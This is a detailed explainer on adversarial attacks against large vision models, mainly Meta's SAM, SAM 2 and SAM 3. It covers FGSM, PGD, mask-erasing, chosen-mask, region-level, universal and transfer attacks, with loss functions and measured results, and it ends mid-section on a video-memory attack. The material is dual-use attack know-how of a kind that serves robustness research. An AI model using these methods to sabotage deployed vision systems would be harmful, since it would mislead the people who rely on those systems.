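# Security and Privacy Weaknesses of Large Vision Models Such as SAM

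## What are large vision models, and what kinds of attack are they open to?

A large vision model, or vision foundation model, is a neural network that a developer pretrains on a very large collection of images and many other people reuse for their own tasks. The best-known example is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in photographs. Meta released it in 2023, followed by SAM 2 in 2024 and SAM 3 in 2025. Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP do the more basic job of turning an image into numbers that other programs can use.

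An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a large vision model makes a mistake, plant hidden behaviour in the model during training, find out which photographs the developer trained it on, or build a copy of it from its outputs. None of these attacks is new. It is less clear whether the size, generality and reuse of large vision models make these attacks worse, and this depends a good deal on how the models work.

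### Classification, segmentation and reuse

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A segmenter outputs one or more masks, each the set of pixels that the model assigns to an object. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the older variants of segmentation. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class from a predefined list, so two cars parked bumper to bumper form a single "car" region. Instance segmentation separates the two cars, and panoptic segmentation combines both kinds of output for a whole scene. In interactive segmentation, a person clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the program returns an outline that the person can correct.

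A conventional vision model does one of these jobs with a fixed list of labels. A street-scene segmenter may have a label for "road" but none for "dolphin", and adding one requires collecting labelled pictures of dolphins and training the model again. Attacks on such a model therefore usually try to make it assign the wrong label from its list to an image or to some of the image's pixels.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation model as a large network, pretrained on massive and diverse data, that people can adapt to a wide range of applications. The survey covers language models, multimodal models, and image and video generators. SAM fits the definition, although the survey has no separate class for segmentation models.

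*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes the usual way to adapt a large vision model. Most users cannot afford pretraining, so a large company trains an image encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numerical features) and shares it. A customer freezes the encoder, adds one or more small layers on top, and trains only those layers on a modest set of labelled images to produce a downstream model. Jia and colleagues call the shared encoder a single point of failure for all the downstream models built this way. Other users use the model unchanged within a larger system. For SAM, Zhang and colleagues list medical image analysis, photo editing, video tracking and 3D reconstruction among the uses that appeared within months of its release.

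### One image through SAM

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how SAM responds when someone clicks on a man's striped shirt in a photograph.

The image encoder runs first. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. It takes the photograph at 1024 × 1024 pixels and produces a 64 × 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position. These features describe the whole image and do not depend on the click, so SAM computes them once and reuses them for every click.

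The prompt encoder then turns the click into a list of 256 numbers by adding a code for the click's position to a learned code for "foreground" or "background". A background click marks something to leave out. A box becomes two such lists, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right corner. A user can also supply a rough mask, which the prompt encoder shrinks to the size of the feature grid and adds to that grid.

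The last component is the mask decoder, a small network of two transformer layers. In each layer, information passes both ways between the prompt and the image features. The decoder then enlarges the result fourfold in each direction and computes, for every location, the probability that it belongs to the object. Applying a threshold to these probabilities gives the mask. Mintun and colleagues report that the decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation and that, once the image features have been computed, a click yields a mask in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

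A click on a shirt is ambiguous, since the user may want the shirt, one stripe or the whole man. SAM therefore returns three masks for a single click, typically a whole, a part and a subpart, and ranks them by an estimate of their own quality. That estimate is of a quantity called intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

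If the true object and the predicted mask each cover 1,000 pixels and share 800, their combined area is 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Identical masks score 1 and masks with no overlap score 0. Earlier studies cited by Mintun and colleagues found 85 to 91% agreement between human annotators. The mean IoU over many cases is called the mIoU, and most papers on attacking SAM report the damage as a drop in mIoU.

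The score from which such a fall is measured depends on the number of clicks. In tests on pictures of people, Mintun and colleagues measured an mIoU of about 55% with one click and about 90% with three. Most of that gap arose because a single click is ambiguous, and SAM outlined a shirt where the reference mask showed a person. A low score after one click is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model.

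SAM returns masks without labels. The annotators who helped to build its training set of 1.1 billion masks did not record what the objects were, and *SAM 2++* (2025) describes SAM as class-agnostic. Mintun and colleagues tried text prompts, using a modified training procedure, but only as a proof of concept. To get labelled objects, a developer has to combine SAM with another system, such as a detector that finds cats and passes their bounding boxes to SAM as prompts. SAM can also run in a fully automatic mode, in which the user gives no prompt. The software places a 32 × 32 grid of points over the image, treats each point as a click, and discards duplicate and doubtful masks, which leaves about 100 masks for a typical photograph.

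The masks have no labels to change, so an attacker has to target their shape, location or existence. Every prompt uses the same stored image features, so a change to the image that corrupts those features could also corrupt the masks for prompts the attacker has never seen.

### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 add

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the same task to video. A user clicks on an object in one frame, and the model follows it through the rest. After each frame, a memory encoder combines the predicted mask with the image features and stores the result in a memory bank, which holds a limited number of recent frames and, separately, the frames the user prompted. A step called memory attention then uses these stored features to adjust those of the next frame before the decoder processes them. SAM 2 also predicts whether the object is visible in the current frame, since it may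 have passed behind something.

Ravi and colleagues treat a single photograph as a video of one frame, so the memory is empty and the model behaves like SAM. In a longer video, a wrong mask on one frame enters the memory bank and influences the masks on later frames. Users can correct such errors with another click.

SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets the user type a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. The user can also give an example, with or without a phrase. If the user draws a box around one dog, SAM 3 looks for all the dogs, whereas SAM and SAM 2 mask only the dog inside the box. Phrases have to be simple, and for longer instructions Carion and colleagues pair SAM 3 with a language model that breaks them down.

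In SAM 3, a detector finds the objects that match a phrase in each frame, and a tracker inherited from SAM 2 follows them from frame to frame. Both use the same image encoder. The detector combines the image features with those of the phrase, scores a set of candidate objects, and multiplies each score by a presence score for whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The training vocabulary was much wider than is usual for segmenters, with about 4 million distinct noun phrases in the carefully checked part of the data. Phrase prompts reintroduce something like a label, so an attacker could try to make "person" return nothing or return a lamp post.

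### DINOv2 and CLIP

DINOv2 is a general image encoder that, unlike SAM, takes no prompts and produces no masks. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images without labels or captions. They trained a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network when the two received different crops of the same picture or when some of the student's patches were hidden. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, and its features can be used for classification, segmentation and other tasks without fine-tuning.

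*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, describes training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learn together, so that an image's features lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This lets CLIP classify images without any training on the task. Jia and colleagues explain that a user writes "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the sentence whose features are most similar to those of the image. Because the labels are just text, anyone can rewrite them.

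### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can reach

Jia and colleagues sort the problems of pretrained encoders by the classic aims of information security. Confidentiality covers the training images and the model's weights, both of which may be private. Integrity covers correct behaviour, which an attacker can damage in training, in use, or in both. They add one availability problem, attacks that slow a model down, which has been little studied in large vision models. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead sort by the direction of influence between data and model: poisoned data harm a model, a model leaks its data, or one model is used to copy another. Their scheme makes it easier to see how attacks interact. They cite work in which poisoning made membership inference more effective, and other work in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy.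 Sorting by the attacker's goal and access is more practical for a reader who wants to know who could carry out which attack.

| The attacker wants | Kind of attack | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output | Adversarial example: a slightly altered input | The input image, together with the weights, answers to queries, or a similar public model |
| Hidden behaviour | Data poisoning, or a backdoor that a trigger in the image switches on | Part of the training data, the training process or the weights; for a backdoor, later also the input image |
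| Knowledge of the training data | Membership inference (was this image in the training set?), or reconstruction of images | The model's outputs or features; sometimes the weights |
| The model itself | Model extraction: training a copy on the model's answers | Queries |

What an attacker can do depends most on whether he has the model's weights. In a white-box attack he has them and can compute anything the owner could. In a black-box attack he does not, and works from the model's outputs or from a different model that he hopes is similar. White-box access is the ordinary situation for SAM, SAM 2, SAM 3 and DINOv2, because Meta has published their weights, whereas it is often a pessimistic assumption for a conventional model in a company's own product. Publication also makes it pointless to copy these four models, so extraction is a concern for private encoders and for private models fine-tuned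 from public ones.

Researchers first demonstrated each of these kinds of attack on conventional models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks to earlier work by Szegedy and others on image classifiers. The studies of model extraction that Wang and Luan cite go back to 2016. Poisoning, backdoors and membership inference were known problems for ordinary classifiers well before Meta released SAM.

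### Adversarial examples, step by step

Let $x$ be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $f$ a model, $y$ the correct answer, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

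Here $n$ is the number of values in the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in $\delta$, and the limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For a classifier, $y$ is a label. For SAM, the model also takes a prompt, $y$ is a mask, and the loss adds up errors over all the mask's pixels. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer $t$ and minimises the loss between the model's output and $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes targeted attacks in the same form.

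A common budget is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a change of at most 8 steps in each colour, about 3% of the range. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 250, the attacker may move red from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255. Blue stops at 255 because attack programs clip higher values to that maximum, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The pixel might end up as 128, 56 and 255, a slightly different shade of the same colour. Every other pixel may change by as much, each in its own direction.

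The budget is a conventional limit meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice, and a real attacker need not stay within it. Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified it more strictly, arguing that a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than 1/255 because an 8-bit file discards them. A budget of 8/255 is well above that threshold, so people justify it by the limits of human eyesight instead.

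The remaining problem is to find a good $\delta$ among an enormous number of candidates. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does it in one step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ indicates whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In the example, the red value changes to either 112 or 128 in one step. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as developers do in training, but with respect to the image instead of the weights.

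Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $a$, and each of the $n$ input values moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon a n$. For a fixed budget $\epsilon$, the shift therefore grows with the size of the image, and a SAM input of 1024 × 1024 pixels in three colours has more than 3 million values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their attacks fit that account. With a budget of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a stronger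 network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full range is visible, though people can still read the digits. On an ordinary photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to make the GoogLeNet classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

A larger budget did little to strengthen FGSM's single-step attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of around 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for budgets between 2 and 32 out of 255. The likely reason is that the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and a large step lands where that description no longer holds.

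Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted one. With steps of 2/255, the red value of 120 might go to 122 and 124, return to 122 when the gradient changes sign, and then climb to 128, where it stays even if the next step would take it to 130. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget but otherwise closely resembles the iterative gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the iterative method gave better results than FGSM. PGD takes more computation, because forty steps need forty gradients, and for SAM each gradient involves a pass through the large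 image encoder.

Both methods need the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's answers to many queries, or compute an adversarial example on another model and try it on the target. The second approach depends on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that classifiers with different designs, trained on different portions of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

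## Can a nearly invisible change to an image make SAM miss an object?

A nearly invisible change can make SAM miss an object if the attacker has SAM's weights, which anyone can download. In studies from 2023 and 2024, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 made the original SAM return an almost empty mask for objects that it normally outlined well. The earliest attack worked best when the attacker knew exactly where the user would click. Later attacks did not need this knowledge, and some added the same pattern to every photograph. Most of the attacks were much weaker against a version of SAM whose weights the attacker did not have.

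These results are for the original SAM. More recent work targets its successors. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacks SAM 2, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) addresses the phrase-based task that SAM 3 introduced.

### Removing a mask instead of changing a label

An attack on a classifier or conventional segmenter succeeds if it changes the labels of images or pixels. SAM's masks have no labels, as *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) points out, so success must be defined differently for attacks on SAM.

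SAM's output also depends on the prompt. In a photograph of a man walking a dog, a click on the dog should produce a different mask from a click on the man. A perturbation that ruins one mask may leave the other intact.

In *Attack-SAM*, the basic goal of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) was to remove the mask. SAM's decoder gives every pixel a score, and the pixels with scores above zero form the mask. The attacker therefore tries to push the positive scores below zero, so that little or none of the mask remains.

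Their loss for this purpose is ClipMSE, short for clipped mean squared error. If $s_i(x,p)$ is the score of pixel $i$ for image $x$ and prompt $p$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i\Big(\max\big(s_i(x+\delta,\,p),\,-10\big)+10\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The attacker wants to minimize this loss, so FGSM and PGD move the image against the gradient instead of along it. Zhang and colleagues chose −10 as the target because background pixels often score near that value. A target well below zero also leaves a margin, since a pixel at −0.1 could easily return to the mask.

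Suppose a pixel on the dog has a score of +6 and a pixel on the pavement has a score of −14. The dog pixel is 16 above the target of −10, so it adds 16² = 256 to the loss, and the attack pushes its score down strongly. The pavement pixel is already below −10, so clipping raises its value to −10 in the loss calculation, where it adds nothing and has no gradient. Without clipping, it would add (−14 + 10)² = 16, and the attack would use part of its small budget to raise the score towards −10, even though the pixel is already safely in the background.

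Zhang and colleagues tested this with a budget of 8/255 and randomly chosen clicks. They compared the mask for the altered image with SAM's own mask for the original, so the mIoU without an attack is 1.0 by definition. FGSM lowered it to 0.48, and ten PGD steps of 2/255 each lowered it to 0.05. With the unclipped loss, PGD lowered the mIoU only to 0.16, while FGSM did about as well as before (0.49) because a single step rarely takes a score below −10.

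An independent test found less damage. In *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) attacked the largest SAM model on 11,186 images from SA-1B, the dataset Meta used to train SAM. Their strongest attack reduced mIoU from 0.954 to 0.602. They measured damage differently, comparing SAM's masks with the dataset's annotations and keeping the best of the several masks SAM offers for a click, so the attack had to spoil all of them. They also maximised SAM's training loss, which pushes the output away from the correct mask in any direction, not specifically towards an empty mask. When they tried the plain squared-error loss from *Attack-SAM* on street photographs, their results were comparable to the earlier ones, which suggests that the choice of goal explains much of the gap.

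Huang and colleagues also tested SAM on images degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Most of these lowered the mIoU by less than 12% even at the highest of five severity levels, where a person would notice them at once. Blur did the most harm. SAM is therefore fairly robust to damage that isn't designed to fool it, but a far smaller change does more harm if an attacker computes it from the model's weights.

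### When the attacker does not know the click

The mIoU of 0.05 is for an attacker who has the weights and the image and knows exactly where the user will click. That last assumption is hard to justify for an interactive tool, so Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for one point and tested it with another. The mIoU was 0.42, so the attack still did harm but left many usable masks. They suggest that the perturbation acts mainly around the point they optimised it for, since SAM builds the mask around the click.

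To address this, they optimised one perturbation over many points at once. With 100 points, the mIoU on an unseen point fell to 0.12, and with 400 it fell to 0.10, so the extra 300 points made little difference. The attacker therefore does not need to know exactly where the user will click. These tests covered only single clicks, and a user might draw a box instead.

Adding points also weakens the attack on the points it was optimised on, as Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) found in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* when they tried to make SAM return a chosen mask. Different clicks require different changes to the image, and one perturbation has to compromise between them. Here mIoU measures agreement with the mask the attacker wants, so a higher score is better for the attacker. With 100 points, the score was 57.57% on those points and 47.03% on new ones, a smaller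 gap than with fewer points.

### Attacking the image encoder alone

SAM uses the same stored image features for every prompt, so an attacker who corrupts those features does not have to guess the prompt.

Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, wrote this as

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features that the encoder computes from the image, about a million numbers in SAM's case. The attack pushes the features of the altered image as far as it can from those of the original. The formula contains no prompt and no mask, and the attacker never runs the decoder. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the masks will suffer, since the decoder might ignore the features that change most, so the question needed an experiment.

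Croce and Hein attacked the largest SAM model with 100 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. They took 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with careful annotations, and clicked near the middle of each of 589 objects. On clean images, SAM's masks had an mIoU of 59.86% against the annotations. This fell to 16.71% when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, and to 7.33% when the limit was 8/255.

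The attack used the same altered image for every prompt. Extra clicks generally did not restore the right mask, even when the user marked four points on the object and four outside it. With boxes, SAM often returned an almost empty mask, or the part of the box that did not contain the object. The attack failed to erase the mask completely when the box enclosed the whole picture. In the automatic mode, where SAM tries to outline everything, it still outlined a few large areas of uniform colour at the smallest perturbation budget, but not at larger ones. Croce and Hein give example pictures but no scores for boxes and the automatic mode, so it is hard to know how typical these failures are.

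Croce and Hein also found a setting that weakens the attack. SAM's software can cut the image into several crops, segment each one and combine the results. In this multi-crop mode, some objects reappeared, especially small ones, probably because each crop contains only part of a perturbation designed for the whole image. Croce and Hein then computed most of the attack's steps on random crops measuring 30% to 90% of the image's width and height. The new perturbation was more effective than the original in multi-crop mode and slightly less effective in standard mode. Switching modes therefore gives a user little protection against an attacker who expects it.

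Zheng and colleagues developed an encoder-only attack in the same year, with a different aim. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) later extended the idea to systems built on SAM.

### Making SAM return a mask of the attacker's choice

A plausible but wrong mask is harder to notice than a missing one, which may prompt the user to click again. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce such a wrong mask. They first replaced the target of −10 with a positive number and raised the scores until SAM marked the entire image as one object. By setting a separate target for each part of the image, they could also copy a mask to a new position, flip it, or turn the mask of a dog into a circle or a square. In one example, SAM returned the outline of a cow from another photograph when the user clicked on a dog.

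The evidence is a set of selected pictures without scores. Moving a mask was harder than copying it, because the attack also had to erase the original. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a click on a dog return a person's legs, part of the dog remained in the mask. Other results contained small stray patches. The attacker also had to know where the user would click to create each perturbation.

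Zheng and colleagues measured how well a chosen-mask attack works and removed the need to know the click. They picked a second photograph and altered the first until its features resembled those of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

If the match is good, a click at any position returns roughly the mask that SAM would return for the same position in the second photograph. On 100 images with a budget of 8/255, the resulting masks had an mIoU of 75.71% with the target masks, compared with 47.03% when optimising through the decoder with 100 clicks. The simpler calculation did better because it avoided conflicts between the image changes needed for different clicks.

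Matching features works for all prompts but gives the attacker less control, because the masks have to come from a real photograph. *Attack-SAM* let the attacker draw a circular mask anywhere, though only for one prompt.

### Hiding one object from every click

An attacker may want SAM to miss one object but segment the rest of the image normally. A user may not notice that a traffic sign is missing from a street scene, but will suspect the image or the software if every mask fails.

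*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) studies an attacker who draws a rectangle around an object and tries to make SAM fail for any click inside it. A rectangle can contain hundreds of thousands of pixels, and attacking each as a separate click would take too long. Shen and colleagues instead placed a regular grid of points over the rectangle, which covers the area more evenly than randomly chosen points. They computed the ClipMSE loss for each point and minimised the average with PGD.

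They tested the attack on 200 images from SA-1B, with rectangles a third of the picture's width and height. In each test they clicked on a random point in the rectangle, usually not on the grid. The table gives the mIoU with SAM's mask for the clean image. For comparison, they aimed the original *Attack-SAM* method at the centre of the rectangle.

| Perturbation budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
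|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point at the centre | 20.56% | 10.48% | 4.28% | 3.69% |
| Grid of points | 2.99% | 1.75% | 1.52% | 1.27% |

The grid helped most at small budgets. At 8/255, a perturbation for a single central point already worked for most other clicks in the rectangle, so the weakness Zhang and colleagues saw with unknown clicks matters less when the attacker at least knows the area. The attacker still needs the model's weights and the image. In an example picture, SAM outlines the objects outside the rectangle normally but fails to separate a corgi inside it.

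### One pattern for every image

All the perturbations described so far require a new calculation for each image, with tens or hundreds of passes through a large encoder. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes the model to make errors when added to most images. The attacker computes it once and can then apply it instantly to unseen images, even in a live stream.

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first ran an attack like *Attack-SAM* but switched to a different training image at every step. With a budget of 10/255, the resulting pattern lowered mIoU to 59.50% on 100 unseen images from SA-1B, compared with 86.97% for random noise of the same size. The same procedure on a single fixed image lowered it to 0%. Han and colleagues suspect that each new image pulled the pattern towards a different goal.

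They then treated the pattern as an input in its own right and looked for one whose features stay recognisable whatever photograph lies underneath. Let $q$ be the encoder's features for the pattern alone, $k_+$ those for the pattern added to a random photograph, and $k_1,\dots,k_N$ the stored features of $N$ ordinary photographs. The attacker minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

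The products measure how similar two sets of features are, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.1, that controls how much weight the most similar photographs receive. The loss is small when adding a photograph hardly changes the pattern's features and those features differ from those of ordinary photographs. Contrastive learning uses this kind of loss to train encoders, but this attack keeps the encoder fixed and changes only the pattern.

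The new pattern lowered the mIoU to 15.01%. The number of stored photographs mattered a great deal, since the mIoU was 38.91% with only one. The features from SAM's encoder help to explain why the attack works. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the features of a photograph and its altered version had a similarity of 0.40, lower than the average of 0.55 for two unrelated photographs.

Because the calculation uses only the encoder, the pattern works with different kinds of prompts, but its effect depends on the prompt. With a click, the mask shrinks to a small area around the point, while with a box, it grows and its edge blurs. Han and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the pattern makes the scores inside and outside the object more alike, so the larger region tends to dominate.

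Croce and Hein built a universal pattern more directly, by adding up their feature-distance objective over 100 ADE20K images. On other images from the same dataset, the pattern lowered the mIoU from 59.86% to 11.24% with a budget of 8/255, close to the 7.33% they reached by attacking each image separately. With a budget of 1/255, it lowered the mIoU only to 58.98%, so the very small changes that defeat SAM have to fit the particular image. Croce and Hein also noted that universal patterns might be useful to people who want to stop software from automatically processing the photographs they share online.

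The strongest universal results on the original SAM come from Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*. Their attack runs the whole model, including the decoder, and deals with unknown prompts by sampling them. For each training image, it gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into a rough map of the main objects. It then combines two kinds of loss:

- One pushes the scores of object pixels below zero and those of background pixels above zero, which confuses the distinction between them.
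- The other splits the image into fine detail, such as texture, and coarse structure, such as overall shapes. It rewards changes to the fine detail and penalises changes to the coarse structure. Zhou and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

They built each pattern from 100 images, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on 2,000 others. On SA-1B, the mIoU fell from 77.21% to 0.14% with clicks and from 89.41% to 5.19% with boxes. Inverted masks could also produce scores this low, but the example outputs are nearly blank. Patterns built from other datasets also worked on SA-1B. With clicks, one built from ADE20K scenes lowered the mIoU to 5.81%, and one built from Cityscapes street scenes worked too, though less well, lowering it to 22.11%.

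Zhou and colleagues say the attack works under any form of prompt, but in their own tests its strength varied with the prompt and the dataset. When they built a pattern with clicks and tested it with boxes, the mIoU on SA-1B fell by 62 points, to about 27%. In the same kind of test on MS-COCO, another standard collection of everyday photographs, it fell by only 25 points, from 79% to about 54%. Patterns built with boxes were more effective when tested with clicks. A box gives SAM more information about the object's extent, which probably makes the model both more accurate and harder to mislead.

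Zhou and colleagues turned *Attack-SAM* into a universal attack to compare it with DarkSAM. With click prompts on SA-1B, it lowered the mIoU by only about 10 points, while DarkSAM lowered it by 77. The comparison is weak evidence of how well *Attack-SAM* works in its intended use, but it is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that running a single-image method over many images is not enough to make a good universal attack.

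### When the attacker lacks the target's weights

The attacks in the table below all compute gradients through some version of SAM, but they differ in what the attacker has to know in advance.

| Attack | Weights used | Knowledge of the prompt | Image known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one point | Whole model | Exact click | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, many points | Whole model | Only that it is a click | Yes |
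| Croce and Hein, separate images | Encoder | None | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, matched features | Encoder | None | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, grid of points | Whole model | Area of the click | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, universal | Encoder | None | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, universal | Whole model | None, but the type of prompt helps | No |

Zhou and colleagues call their setting "quasi-black-box" because the attacker sees neither the user's images nor the user's prompts. The attacker does have the model's official weights, and so has white-box access to the model itself. This assumption is realistic for the public SAM, but it fails when a company runs a different or modified version. The attack then has to transfer to that version.

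The simplest case is transfer between the three sizes of SAM that Meta released, which use ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H encoders and have 91, 308 and 636 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues computed their chosen-mask attack on the smallest model, where it scored 75.71%. The same images scored 26.36% on ViT-L and 22.78% on ViT-H. Training the perturbation so that the borrowed features still dominated when mixed with patches of the original photograph raised these scores to 30.92% and 26.58%, and doubling the budget to 16/255 raised them to 41.73% and 35.17%. These are weak results, because two masks that start from the same click overlap somewhat by chance, and forcing a particular mask on an unseen model remained difficult even within the same family.

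Removing a mask transfers better, since almost any serious error is enough. Shen and colleagues' grid attack at first transferred poorly, with an mIoU at 8/255 of 1.52% on ViT-B and 40.75% on ViT-H. To compute each step of a revised attack, they added a little noise to the image, split it into frequencies (from broad shapes to fine texture), multiplied each frequency by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and converted the result back into an image. They repeated this several times and averaged the resulting steps. Different models rely on different frequencies, so a perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on any one model. The mIoU on ViT-H fell to 9.34%.

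The attack's results varied widely on systems that other groups derived from SAM or built as faster alternatives. At 8/255, the mIoU was 2.61% on the smallest version of HQ-SAM, whose design is close to SAM's, but 57.01% on MobileSAM, a lightweight version of SAM, and 55.38% on the larger version of Fast-SAM. The smaller version of EfficientSAM scored only 7.75%, but its score was almost the same at 2/255 (8.06%) as at 16/255 (7.13%), which suggests that something other than the perturbation accounts for much of the low score.

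Transfer between less closely related models was even weaker. Croce and Hein added the universal pattern they had built on SAM to images for SEEM, another promptable segmenter with a different encoder, and SEEM's output stayed mostly stable. Zhang and colleagues attacked SAM with perturbations from an image classifier, but these removed only some of SAM's masks.

Shen and colleagues also computed perturbations for a few hand-picked images on their own copy of the smallest model, then uploaded the altered images to Meta's public SAM demonstration. Some of the attacks worked, but not for every click in the chosen rectangle, and they were less effective against the online service than against the models in the laboratory. They suspect that the service processes images before segmenting them or uses some other countermeasure. They could not run enough tests through the web interface to measure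 a success rate.

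## Are SAM 2 and SAM 3 open to the same attacks?

SAM 2 and SAM 3 are open to the same kinds of attack as SAM, but methods designed for SAM often work poorly on them. DarkSAM left the original SAM with almost no correct masks but reduced SAM 2's accuracy by less than a quarter. Newer attacks do far more damage with input changes of similar size, because they are designed for SAM 2's video memory and SAM 3's phrase prompts. Nearly all the evidence concerns attackers who have the model's weights, which Meta has published for both.

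### Why attacks made for SAM weaken on SAM 2

*Vanish into Thin Air* tests several older attacks on SAM and SAM 2, using videos from the standard datasets YouTube-VOS and MOSE. With perturbations limited to 10/255, DarkSAM lowered SAM's average mIoU by 98.25% of its original value and SAM 2's by 22.26%. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the information SAM 2 carries over from one frame to the next.

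SAM needs a new prompt for every frame, whereas SAM 2 keeps using the prompt from the first frame to guide later masks. To test how much this protects SAM 2, the researchers computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all the others. SAM 2 remained fairly accurate even with a perturbation budget of 32/255, more than three times the budget at which DarkSAM had defeated SAM. The researchers note that SAM 2 may also be more robust because of its newer design and more varied training data, and this experiment cannot separate that explanation from the effect of the prompt.

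SAM 2 segments each video frame using its memory of earlier frames as well as the frame itself. When researchers altered a single frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still segmented it well because memory attention combines the current frame's features with those of the unaltered earlier frames. When they altered the earlier frames too, the mask on the current frame became noticeably worse. They show this with example pictures rather than average scores, but it fits how the model works. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both the current frame and SAM 2's memory of earlier ones.

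### How UAP-SAM2 attacks the memory

UAP-SAM2, the attack in *Vanish into Thin Air*, is a universal perturbation that the attacker adds to every frame of every video. To keep the pattern from depending on a particular prompt, the researchers divided each training frame into 256 regions and placed a random prompt in each. They then combined three goals:

- The pattern pushes the scores of object pixels towards the background, with most effect on pixels whose scores are already close to the threshold.
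- It moves the encoder's features for the altered frame away from those of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. This uses a contrastive loss, as Han and colleagues' attack on SAM did.
- It makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike.

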